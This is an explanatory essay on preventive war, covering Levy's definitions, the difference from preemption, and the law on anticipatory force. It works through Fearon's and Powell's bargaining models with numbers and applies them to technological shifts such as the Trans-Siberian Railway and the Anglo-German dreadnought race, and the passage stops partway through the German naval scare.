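# Preventive War and Shifts in Military Technology

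## What preventive war is and how it differs from preemption

A preventive war is one that a state starts mainly because it expects a rival to grow stronger and would rather fight now than later. In the spring of 1875 General Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, pressed for one against France, which had recovered remarkably quickly from its defeat by Germany in 1871. Moltke estimated that a bill before the French parliament would quickly add 144,000 soldiers to the army and let France field 19 army corps against Germany's 18. He concluded that France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and that 100,000 more Germans would die in that war than in one fought soon. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, shared the worry about France but refused to go to war over it. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone, 2016) recounts the episode.

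### The narrow definition and its rivals

Moltke's case rested largely on a count of soldiers. The political scientist Jack Levy also focuses on military strength. His *Preventive War* (2011) defines preventive war as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. A power shift is a change in how well each of two states would do in a war against the other. The declining state expects to lose relative power to the rising state. A state whose army grows every year is still declining if its rival's army grows faster. Even if the rival never overtakes it, the shift can reduce the stronger state's bargaining leverage, especially when the rival is about to cross a military threshold such as building a first nuclear weapon.

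The declining state fears growing demands from a stronger neighbour, and perhaps a later war on worse terms. The rising state could promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. The declining state has a window of opportunity while it still holds an advantage that it expects to lose. German generals thought they had such a window in 1887, when they called for an attack on Russia. New repeating rifles, artillery and high-explosive shells would bring Germany's relative strength to a peak in 1888, and the generals expected the advantage to disappear over the next several years.

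States can try to halt a decline through rearmament, alliances or economic reform, but Levy counts only the use of force as preventive. Other scholars use broader definitions. Jonathan Renshon includes any action fought to forestall a grave threat to national security, and he counts the loss of status or prestige as such a threat. The historian Paul Schroeder keeps the idea that states fight because they think war now is better than war later, but he argues that some did so because they expected international order to break down. They cared more about restoring that order than about destroying a rival's army.

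Levy objects that these definitions put too many things under one heading and make causes harder to tell apart. The objection is a good one for anyone who wants to know whether power shifts cause wars, because if a war over prestige also counts as preventive, a long list of preventive wars proves nothing about shifting power. But the narrow definition leaves out wars in which leaders reasoned much as Moltke did, but about a different kind of threat.

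A definition can also be too narrow. The historian Fritz Fischer would call a war preventive only if the target really intended to attack within a few years. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), answered that the term describes the attacker's motive, so it depends on what the attacker believes, even if those beliefs are mistaken.

### Preemption

In a preemptive war, the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike and sees an advantage in striking first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes preemption, the wish to strike first rather than second, from prevention, the wish to fight sooner rather than later. In practice, the two motives can be distinguished by what the attacker fears, how soon it expects the danger, and who gains from delay.

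In 1875, Moltke feared the army France would have by 1877, though he did not think a French attack was imminent. A government considering preventive war has to forecast its rival's strength years ahead, which is largely guesswork, and it tends to infer hostile intentions from the rival's general character or situation. A government considering preemption faces forces that already exist, but it has the difficult task of judging, often within days, whether the enemy's preparations mean it has decided to attack.

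A state that expects an attack in the distant future has no need to preempt today, because it can wait to see whether the danger passes and preempt later if it does not. A declining state cannot do this, because it grows weaker as it waits. It therefore wants a war soon, or at least will concede little to avoid one, while a preempting state may want no war at all but feel that it has no choice.

Delay normally helps the rising state and hurts the declining one. The political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder used this to distinguish prevention from preemption, arguing that both sides are tempted to preempt but only the declining side is tempted to wage preventive war. Levy thinks both claims are wrong. The stronger side in a crisis may prefer to absorb the first blow, as Israel did in 1973, when the political damage from attacking first outweighed the military gain. Two states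 can also each believe that delay helps the other, if at least one of them has misjudged the trend. Levy's possible example is the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Before the war, France feared the rise of Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms.

Who fires first is a poor guide to motive. A state that wants a preventive war may try to provoke its rival into starting it, to win support at home and abroad. In 1914, for example, German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

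### A motive that varies in strength

A war can have both preventive and preemptive motives. In 1914 German leaders believed Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, and once the July crisis began, widespread faith in the offensive gave several governments a reason to strike before their enemies did. Levy considers this combination particularly destabilising. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is also hard to classify. The threat was long-term, as in prevention, but Israeli leaders believed they had to act at once or lose the chance, a time pressure typical of preemption. To accommodate such cases, RAND places both kinds of attack on a continuum of "anticipatory attack".

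*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), an Office of Net Assessment report for the Pentagon, goes further and describes much of the distinction as a moral preference. This seems too strong, because both motives can contribute to one decision and still have different remedies. A state that shelters and disperses its aircraft removes much of its enemy's reason to strike first, but it does not reassure a neighbour who fears how strong it will be in ten years.

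Mixed cases make it awkward to sort wars into preventive ones and others, so Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, the belief that if war may come, it is better fought now than later because one's relative power is falling. Calling a war "preventive" names it after one cause when it usually had several, and leaves unclear how much the motive must have mattered. Levy can think of no war for which it was enough by itself. It may have been necessary for Israel's Sinai campaign against Egypt in 1956, but so were other conditions. Counting every war in which the motive appears would make the label too broad to be useful, since the strategist Colin Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, finds prevention prominent among the reasons for nearly all wars. Scholars can, however, compare the strength of the motive across cases, including those in which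 no war followed. Levy keeps the phrase "preventive war" for convenience, and applies it to a strategy or to a war whose primary cause was the preventive motivation.

In the 1987 article Levy proposed that the strength of this motivation depends on four expectations held by the declining state's leaders:

- the rate at which their military power will decline relative to the rival's
- the margin by which they will be inferior in the future
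- the probability of a later war
- the probability of winning a war now at acceptable cost

The rate of a rival's rise matters partly because leaders cannot see where the trend will end. They take a fast rise as a sign that the rival will overtake them by a wide margin. A fast rise also leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement. The margin determines how badly a later war would go, and so how much the declining state would have to concede to avoid it. It also matters whether the inferiority will last. In the mid-1930s Britain expected Germany's gain to be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical reason it chose appeasement.

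Preventive arguments most easily go wrong in judging the probability of a later war. Moltke's 100,000 additional deaths, for example, would follow from waiting only if war came anyway. Suppose that a war in 1875 would have killed 100,000 Germans and a war in 1877 would have killed 200,000. Attacking in 1875 would certainly lead to the 100,000 deaths, while the expected deaths from waiting are 200,000 multiplied by the chance of the later war. Counting German lives alone, attacking is better only if the later war is more likely than not. Leaders who call a war inevitable in effect set that chance at one, although Levy presumes that they usually mean only that it is very high. Israeli leaders reasoned this way after Egypt bought arms from Czechoslovakia in 1955. They believed that a "second round" with Egypt was bound to come, and their failure to obtain weapons from France or the United States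 strengthened the case for acting early.

Weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals that are pulling further ahead, because they are unlikely to win. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an important exception. A state with an enormous lead over a small, growing opponent also has less reason to attack, because it faces no immediate threat to its position. On this reasoning, the motive for preventive war should be strongest when a state can still win but can foresee a time when it could not.

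Levy expected other factors to matter, such as leaders' attitude to risk, the army's influence over policy and the government's security at home. None of this makes war automatic. Bismarck accepted that Germany's relative power was slipping, feared French intentions and never disputed the General Staff's confidence that it could win. But he doubted the value of victory, because he thought a war fought only to keep France weak might unite Russia, Austria and Britain against Germany.

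### Preventive strikes

A state can act on the same motive by launching a preventive strike, a limited attack meant to destroy or delay a rival's future capability rather than to start a full-scale war. Israel carried out such strikes against the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. The US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, by contrast, was a preventive war.

Before a preventive war, an attacker mainly needs to know whether it can defeat the rival. For a preventive strike, Levy's key variables are whether a limited attack will do enough damage, how likely the target is to respond and how much harm that would do to the attacker, and how long the target would need to rebuild. If it could rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. But a strike carries fewer risks than a war, and Levy suggests that it may be the more common choice when leaders do not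 think war is inevitable. Gray, who defends preventive action as an occasional necessity, prefers a raid to an invasion and occupation because he doubts that the United States can remodel foreign societies by force. The attacker does not fully control whether a strike stays limited, however, because the target can respond with force and turn it into a war.

### The legal position

International law accepts preemption far more readily than prevention because preemption responds to an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when a force from the Canadian side burned it in 1837. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster argued that a state may act in self-defence before an attack only if the need is "instant, overwhelming", and leaves no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Since 1945, Article 2(4)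 of the United Nations Charter has barred member states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or independence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take those words literally, while others hold that the older right to forestall an imminent attack survives.

The Bush administration tried to broaden the definition of preemption in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. A chapter of that strategy, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, argued that terrorists and "rogue states" could use weapons of mass destruction without warning. The United States should therefore "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and be ready to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* (O'Hanlon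 and Rice, 2002) pointed out that this stretched the word "preemption" to cover preventive war. A UN panel rejected the administration's claim in 2004. According to *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel on Threats*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, the panel accepted force against an imminent attack but held that a state with a good case for preventive action should take it to the Security Council. A critic writing for the Hoover Institution replied that no responsible policymaker would wait for a known nuclear plot to become imminent. Gray calls preventive action "legal enough" but concedes that this reading of the law places no constraint on going to war, which is a strong reason to doubt it. The panel's answer also has a weakness, because Article 27 of the Charter requires the concurring votes of the Council's permanent members for such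 a decision. A declining state therefore could not expect approval to attack a rising rival that holds one of those seats.

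## Why a shift in power can lead to a war both sides would rather avoid

War destroys lives, money and often part of whatever the two sides are fighting over. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, both would gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how this idea led scholars, who used to picture states as seeking victory, to treat war mostly as a failure of bargaining. A theory of preventive war then has to explain why the rising state does not avert war by making concessions to the declining one.

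### Why some deal normally beats fighting

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the argument with two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, less the $20). Neither should accept less than that, but both do better with any split that gives each at least $31 than with a fight. Such splits exist because agreeing saves the $40 the two would have spent on fighting.

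The same holds for unequal rivals. Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, the prize is worth 1, and the war would cost the two states c(A) and c(B). War is then worth p − c(A) to A and 1 − p − c(B) to B, so both states prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between p − c(A) and p + c(B). Fearon calls these settlements the bargaining range. A stronger state can demand a larger share, but its strength does not eliminate the range.

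This result needs three assumptions. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they do not know it. Their leaders must not enjoy all-or-nothing gambles, and the prize must be divisible. The last assumption looks doubtful for a throne or a holy city, but states can add money or concessions on other matters. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that two states could draw lots for an indivisible territory, with the same odds of winning as in a war. This would spare both states the deaths and expense of a war, but the loser of the draw could then fight anyway.

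Hidden information can still prevent a deal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about its own army than Russia did, but it could not prove its strength without endangering its war plans. But better information does not always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. To isolate the effect of shifting power, Fearon and Powell assume that both sides know everything relevant, including how their strength will change.

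### The promise that a rising state would break

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner holds the prize from then on. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability 0.7, but in the second with probability only 0.2.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the entire first-period prize, which is worth 1. In the second period, war would bring the declining state only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it would accept an offer of 0.1, and a rising state that sets the terms will offer no more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

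Both states would prefer a peaceful bargain to war. War gives the rising state 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it promised its rival the whole of the first prize and 0.4 of the second, the declining state would get 1.4 and the rising state 0.6, each 0.1 more than from war. But in the second period, the rising state could cut its rival's share from 0.4 to 0.1 without provoking a war. Even if it had to fight to escape the bargain, it could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 it would get by keeping its promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it would not believe the promise.

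Now suppose the declining state's later odds are 0.5. A war in the second period would be worth 0.4 to it, so the rising state could not push it below that share. Peace is then worth up to 1.4 to the declining state, more than the 1.3 from fighting now, so a deal holds. The declining state does not have to trust the rising state, because its remaining strength protects its share.

In the version of Fearon's model that ends in war, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. Unlike Moltke in 1875, it does not expect a later war. If it waited, the two sides would settle peacefully in the second period. Neither side has misjudged the odds, and the rising state need not be especially aggressive. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. The United States worried about how much leverage Iraq would have if it dominated the region's oil, though it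 did not expect Iraq to invade America after taking Kuwait.

The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than conceding, the rising state would gain no leverage from its growth, and the declining state would not need to fight in the first period. But in the second period the declining state would gain no more by fighting than by conceding, so the rising state would not believe its threat to fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that promises of restraint about advanced AI face the same difficulty.

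### Powell's general condition

The figure of 1.1 for peace depends on the assumption that the rising state dictates terms once it is strong. On that assumption, war follows in this example whenever the declining state's chance of winning a later war is below 0.4. If the declining state could negotiate better terms, it might get more from peace. Powell's condition shows when no deal is possible, whoever sets the terms.

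Call the rising state 1 and the declining state 2. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the payoffs that each can guarantee itself at time t by using force, and B is the total value of everything they have to divide from then on. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states place on the next period relative to the present one. Bargaining fails if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

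The left side is the discounted increase in what the rising state can guarantee itself. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two states could secure by fighting. If the increase is larger than the surplus, the rising state cannot satisfy its rival with any promise it would later keep.

The rising state can hand over at most the whole of today's prize. In the next period it will never accept less than it could get by fighting, so it can credibly promise only the remainder. If today's prize and that remainder together are worth less than the declining state could win by fighting now, the declining state fights.

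In the worked example, with no discounting, the rising state's guarantee grows from 0.5 now to 0.7 later, a gain of 0.2. The surplus is 2 − (0.5 + 1.3), which is also 0.2, so the case lies exactly on Powell's line. The rising state could credibly leave its rival 0.3 of the second prize, because keeping the other 0.7 is no worse for it than fighting. That would bring the declining state's total to 1.3, the same as war. The table compares this case with others in which the later odds differ.

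| Declining state's later odds | Value of war now | Most it gets from peace if the rising state sets later terms | Most the rising state can credibly promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | A deal holds |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Depends on who sets the terms |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | War if the rising state sets the terms |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | War whoever sets the terms |

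Diplomacy can matter a good deal in the middle of this table, where a rising state could remove its rival's reason to attack by settling for less than it could extract. In the bottom row, even a generous rising state could not do this, because it would do better to fight later than to keep a promise large enough to prevent the attack.

Whether the declining state attacks depends on the cost of war as well as the size of the shift. In Fearon's own model, bargaining continues forever, and the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the declining state's cost of war. As states become more patient, δ approaches 1 and the right side shrinks towards zero. For very patient states, almost any shift is enough to cause an attack, because the one-time cost of war is trivial compared with an endless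 series of losses.

Powell gets a less alarming result by assuming that war permanently destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. If the rising state's chance of winning increases by Δ, patient states fight when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a tenth of the value, the shift must exceed 11 percentage points to cause a war, and if it would destroy a third, the shift must exceed 50. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to cause one.

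### Why speed matters as well as size

A rising state can compensate its declining rival only with what it controls at the time. If power shifts slowly, it can do this a little at each step, but if the same shift happens all at once, it must provide all the compensation beforehand and may not control enough to do so.

An example with three periods shows the difference. Suppose the declining state's odds fall from 0.7 to 0.5 and the rising state sets the terms. A war at the start is worth 3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.0 to the declining state. If the entire fall comes after the first period, the declining state can get up to 1 in that period, but then it can count only on the value of a war over the last two periods, 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9, so it attacks. If its odds fall first to 0.6 and then to 0.5, it can count on 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 after the first period. Peace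 is then worth up to 2.1, and a deal holds. The declining state ends up equally weak in both cases, but the gradual fall leaves it stronger in the second round of bargaining.

A sudden fall to 0.5 causes war here, although a fall to 0.5 did not in the two-period example. The declining state now has a longer future to lose, while the rising state still has only one period's prize to offer before the shift. Borrowing could let the rising state offer more. In the two-period example, a rising state that borrowed slightly more than 0.2 could give its rival enough to make peace worth more than 1.3, and repay the loan from the second period's prize. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the bargaining model and finds that the effect depends on both the kind of power shift and market conditions.

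Powell uses the same condition to explain preemption. A state that bargains gives up the advantage of striking first and lets its rival strike first instead, which amounts to an immediate shift in power. If attacking adds f to a state's chance of winning and being attacked subtracts f, bargaining between patient states breaks down when 2f(1 − d) > d. Prevention and preemption are therefore more closely related than their usual definitions suggest, although the shift comes from the decision to wait in preemption and from changes such as economic growth in prevention.

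### Bargaining over power itself

The discussion so far has assumed that the odds of victory change independently of what the states are dividing. Often, however, what they are dividing is itself a source of strength. A state that gives up territory strengthens its rival with land, people or a better line of defence, and may face a larger demand the next year. That risk may seem a reason to fight rather than make the first concession.

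*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that states can avoid war even when they bargain over territory that adds to military strength. If small transfers of territory change the military odds only slightly, the state making demands can always find a demand small enough that its rival prefers to accept it rather than fight. It takes that territory, grows a little stronger and then takes more. The states approach a rough balance if each piece of land adds little strength, but if each piece adds a lot, the weaker state may shrink until it has almost disappeared, all without a war.

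War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning a war, for instance because the territory conceded includes a mountain pass or high ground such as the Golan Heights. The state that gains the territory cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. Fearon sees something similar in the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell finds that how large the jump must be depends on who makes the offers. If the dissatisfied state makes them, any jump can lead patient states to war. If its opponent does, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value that war destroys. When war destroys a tenth of the value, that is about 11 percentage points.

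A rising state could also offer to limit its power. In the two-period example, it might restrict its growth so that its rival's later odds were 0.5 instead of 0.2. A deal would then hold, and the rising state would get as much as 0.7, compared with 0.5 from a war. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) proves that states never fight in a simple model where they have complete information and can freely trade military capabilities as well as territory. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones, which eased British and Japanese worries about its fast-growing fleet. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the number of treaties implies, because states that expect a hostile reaction may never start a build-up.

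This seriously challenges any theory in which shifting power alone causes war, but Chadefaux's own exceptions cover many of the cases that worry governments most. A state either has a first nuclear weapon or does not, so it may be unable to give up just enough power to reassure a rival without leaving itself exposed. A state also cannot hand over knowledge or morale as it can hand over ships. Because money pays for welfare as well as weapons, a country such as China might refuse to slow its economy merely to reassure its neighbours. Differences in patience can also prevent a deal, since a rising state that cares little about the future will not give up much today, even to a declining state that cares about the future a great deal.

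### When the declining state cannot see what its rival is doing

Many states grow stronger because they decide to arm. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro built that decision into the model. If the declining state can see its rival arming, the threat of a preventive war may be enough to stop the programme.

In the earlier example, suppose the declining state's odds fall from 0.7 to 0.2 only if the rising state starts a weapons programme. If the programme is visible, the declining state attacks, and the rising state is left with 0.5. If the rising state doesn't start a programme, the declining state's odds stay at 0.7, and the rising state can get up to 0.7 from a peaceful settlement. The rising state does better not to arm, so there is no power shift and no war.

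A secret weapons programme is more tempting than an open one. If the declining state always trusted its rival, the rising state could arm unseen and take 0.9 of the second prize. But if the rising state always armed, the declining state would always attack. Because neither pattern can last, the rising state arms only some of the time, and the declining state sometimes attacks on suspicion. Some of those attacks hit a country that was not arming.

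A rising state that has not armed would give up at most 0.9 of the first prize to avoid a war. If the declining state accepts this, it can expect 1.5 in total if its rival is unarmed and 1.0 if its rival has secretly armed. Since war is worth 1.3, the declining state should attack if it thinks the chance of secret arming is above 40 per cent. Denials do not help much, because a state with a hidden programme would deny it too. Debs and Monteiro use this logic to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

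*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a commentary on their article in Political Violence at a Glance, concludes that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. That seems too sweeping. A country does not choose to grow in population or wealth the way it chooses to build weapons, and a rival's threats cannot easily stop that growth. Even in the new model, the declining state would have no reason to attack if its rival could bind itself not to arm, or not to exploit its arms once it had them. The commitment problem therefore remains, and secrecy adds an information problem to it.

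### Decline and power transition

Older theories also connect shifting power with war, but they differ over who attacks and when. In Dale Copeland's dynamic differentials theory, presented in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), a great power with a strong army starts a major war, or a crisis likely to lead to one, because it expects to decline deeply and sees no other way to stop the decline. The danger is greatest when that state leads in military strength but trails its rival in population, resources and industry, because its lead is unlikely to last. Levy places the theory among several in which the main issue is power and the particular dispute is secondary.

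Copeland's dangerous case fits the bargaining model well, since the declining state is likely to win a war now but unlikely to win one later. Copeland also considers the number of great powers, which a two-state model omits. If there are several, an attacker may have to fight a coalition, so Copeland expects it to need a clear military lead over each of the others, whereas if there are only two, a state may attack a near equal. But deep decline alone does not explain why the two sides fail to settle. Explaining that requires something like Powell's condition, which also implies that a severe decline can pass peacefully if it is slow or if war is destructive enough.

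Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, conflicts with the bargaining model more directly. Organski argued that industrialisation changes the distribution of power faster than the international order can adjust, and that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. In its usual form, the theory predicts that the challenger will attack, whereas in the bargaining model the rising state gains by waiting and the declining state attacks.

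The moment when one state overtakes the other also has no special importance in the model. Suppose the prize and costs are the same as before, the rising state sets the later terms, and the declining state's odds fall from 0.9 to 0.6. War now is worth 1.7 to the declining state and peace at most 1.5, so it attacks, although its rival never catches up. If its odds fall from 0.55 to 0.45 instead, its rival does overtake it, but war is worth only 1.0 and peace can be worth up to 1.35.

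In Fearon's 1996 model, war can be most likely when power is moderately unequal, contrary to the claim that equality is dangerous. This happens when states are fighting over territory that adds to their strength and cannot change hands in small enough pieces. If power is roughly balanced, neither side has enough reason to fight, and if it is very unequal, the weaker side has little hope of changing anything.

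None of this refutes Organski, whose challengers may have motives the model leaves out, such as resentment of rules they had no part in making. The rival theories are also hard to test statistically. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a test has to measure the shifts leaders expected, but data on military strength show only the power states had.

### What the model leaves out

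The basic model includes the losses from fighting but leaves out the expense of staying ready to fight. Powell shows that this expense can be a separate reason for war. A state that must pay for enough weapons to deter its rival year after year may prefer to fight once to try to remove the threat permanently, even when the balance of power is not changing. In 1953 President Eisenhower believed that deterrence could work, but he worried in a letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

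Misperception is a larger omission. The states in the worked example know that the odds will fall to 0.2, but real leaders have to guess. A government that expects 0.2 when the true figure is 0.5 will start a war it had no reason to fight. Its rival, knowing the true figure, may not realise that it needs to offer more. Fearon deliberately sets aside irrational leaders to find out whether rational ones could end up at war, but accepts that bias and poor judgement matter in practice.

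The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Leaders may gain from a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses. Powell adds a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power after a victory than after a settlement. The faction may choose war even when its country would gain more from peace. Its domestic opponents would be better off promising it a generous share after it left office, but they could break that promise once they governed. This commitment problem is domestic, so reassurances from the foreign rival about its future power would not solve it.

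Finally, leaders often do not bargain as the model assumes. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, observes that in many wars, perhaps all, both sides make few serious offers and fight for a while to see whether they can win. A commitment problem may partly explain the lack of offers, since there is little point in proposing terms that nobody can enforce. But their absence also makes the theory harder to check, because a historian who finds no offers in the archives cannot easily tell whether the leaders knew that no deal would last or never looked for one. *War Is in the Error Term* objects more broadly that Fearon's explanations identify conditions that are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in fighting is partly a matter of chance.

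## How a new technology becomes a shift in military power

A new weapon rarely changes a state's odds of winning a war as soon as it is invented. It has to work reliably, and the state has to buy it in quantity and train people to use it. Until then, the shift in power is mainly something other governments forecast. They estimate when the build-up will be complete, and if they expect to be much worse off afterwards, they have until then to decide whether to fight.

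Some states get through these steps much faster than others. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) sets out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. An expensive weapon that fits existing routines mostly strengthens rich states. One that requires new kinds of units and careers can leave even a rich, established power behind. States that cannot adopt an innovation may look for a substitute, such as an alliance.

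When a new technology is hard to adopt, the effects on the danger of preventive war are mixed. The difficulty slows the rising state, which gives its rivals time to respond. But it also slows the rivals' efforts to copy the technology, so they may expect the rising state's advantage to last.

Foreign observers can count ships more easily than they can judge training or doctrine, but they may count the wrong kind of ship. By 1914 Britain and Germany had spent years comparing battleships. Germany had only 22 submarines that year, most of them obsolete, while Britain had 88. Submarines still became Germany's most dangerous naval weapon against Britain.

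A declining state needs time to mobilise and win before its rival's new forces can affect the result, so it may have to decide on war months or years before those forces are complete.

### What makes a deadline dangerous

Some technologies are of little use until they are nearly finished, so they produce the large, sudden shifts in power that are most dangerous in the bargaining model. A railway, for example, can carry few troops while there is still a gap in it. A fleet shifts power more gradually because it grows one ship at a time.

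A visible build-up lets rivals estimate when the balance of power will shift and plan around that date, but it also lets them match their response to the size of the threat. If the build-up is secret, they may attack on suspicion alone, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. Rivals have less reason to fight if they expect to copy the technology soon, because their disadvantage will be brief.

It also matters whether an attack could destroy the new capability before it is finished. A few large facilities that take years to replace make a tempting target, which is one reason nuclear programmes have attracted preventive strikes. Destroying a weapon achieves much less if the rival keeps the factories and engineers that produced it.

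### The offence-defence balance

The same increase in forces can be alarming in one period and almost harmless in another. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained this partly by the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis measured the balance partly by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. He also asked whether a state with a given set of forces does better to attack or to wait.

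Suppose a state doubles its army. Its chance of winning a war might rise from 50 per cent to only 55 if defence is strong, but to 75 if attack is easy. If war would destroy a tenth of what is in dispute, Powell's threshold for preventive war is a shift of about 11 percentage points, so the doubling could cause a war only where attack is easy. Easy conquest also lowers the threshold by making wars shorter and less destructive. A strong defence discourages preventive war directly, because the declining state would have to attack.

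Jervis also considered whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. The two are often hard to tell apart, since a railway that brings troops to a frontier can supply either a defence or an invasion.

Leaders act on beliefs about the balance between offense and defense that can be badly wrong. Before 1914, most European general staffs expected offensives to bring quick victories, although machine guns and barbed wire greatly helped defenders. In the 1930s, many French and British planners expected another long stalemate, but Germany then defeated France in six weeks. A government that wrongly thinks conquest is easy will see a rival's modest build-up as a mortal danger and overrate its own chances if it attacks first. Only war properly tests such beliefs, and even its results can be hard to interpret,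 because they depend on numbers and skill as well as technology.

### Japan and the Trans-Siberian Railway

Russia began building a railway across Siberia in 1891. In 1898 it leased Port Arthur, a naval harbour in southern Manchuria, and in 1900 it occupied Manchuria. Japan considered neighbouring Korea vital to its security. By 1903 the railway reached Port Arthur, but it had only a single track and a gap at Lake Baikal, where travellers crossed by ferry and ice disrupted the service in winter. Russia's army was much larger than Japan's, but most of it was thousands of kilometres away in Europe.

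Japan expected the completed railway to suddenly increase Russian power in East Asia. Levy considers this one of the reasons Japan decided to fight, and an example of how crossing a non-nuclear threshold can provoke a preventive response. Russia was also reinforcing its fleet. It had seven battleships at Port Arthur to Japan's six, and five more were nearing completion in the Baltic. On the night of 8 February 1904, Japanese destroyers attacked the ships at Port Arthur without a declaration of war.

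The Japanese were right about the railway. Russia closed the gap at Lake Baikal later that year, and by the summer of 1905 its army in Manchuria was larger than Japan's. But by then Japan had captured Port Arthur and destroyed most of the fleet that Russia had sent from the Baltic. Japan was running out of money, Russia faced a revolution, and the two governments made peace.

The expected shift may not have made a settlement impossible. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Russo-Japanese War*, argue that the two sides failed to make an obvious exchange even though many conditions were favourable. In its simplest form, the exchange would have had Japan accept Russian dominance in Manchuria in return for a free hand in Korea. A commitment problem could explain the failure. In 1902 Russia had promised China that it would leave Manchuria in stages, but it stopped after the first, so Japan had reason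 to doubt any promise that Russia would have to keep after finishing the railway. But Russian leaders were also slow to negotiate and confident that Japan would not dare to attack, so the war came partly from misjudgement as well as from the railway.

### Britain, Germany and the dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered British service in 1906, had ten 12-inch guns, while a modern battleship of 1905 had four. It was also fast, with a top speed of 21 knots. According to Echevarria's *Strategy and Arms Races* (2015), it made about 50 existing British capital ships obsolete. Germany had far fewer old ships that could become obsolete. *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* (Sandhaus) points out that the new design erased Britain's existing lead and gave Germany an opening.

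Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval ministry, had been building a battle fleet since 1898. He hoped that two German capital ships for every three British ones would make war too risky for Britain, which would then have to share power and markets overseas. Germany began building four capital ships a year under the navy bill of 1908, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

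Until the fleet was ready, Germany would pass through what Tirpitz called a danger zone, in which its navy was large enough to alarm Britain but too weak to resist it. Many Germans feared that Britain would attack during this period. They remembered 1807, when the British attacked neutral Copenhagen and took the Danish fleet to keep it out of French hands. Steinberg's *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966) examined the German fear of a similar attack, which Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) describes as a regular theme of German popular culture. In early 1907, a rumour that the British were coming led parents in Kiel to keep their children home from school. The following year, 53 British warships were due to visit Christiania (now Oslo) and Copenhagen. Some German newspapers accused the British of practising landings for an attack on Germany, according to *A German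 Scare* (1908) in New Zealand's Evening Star.

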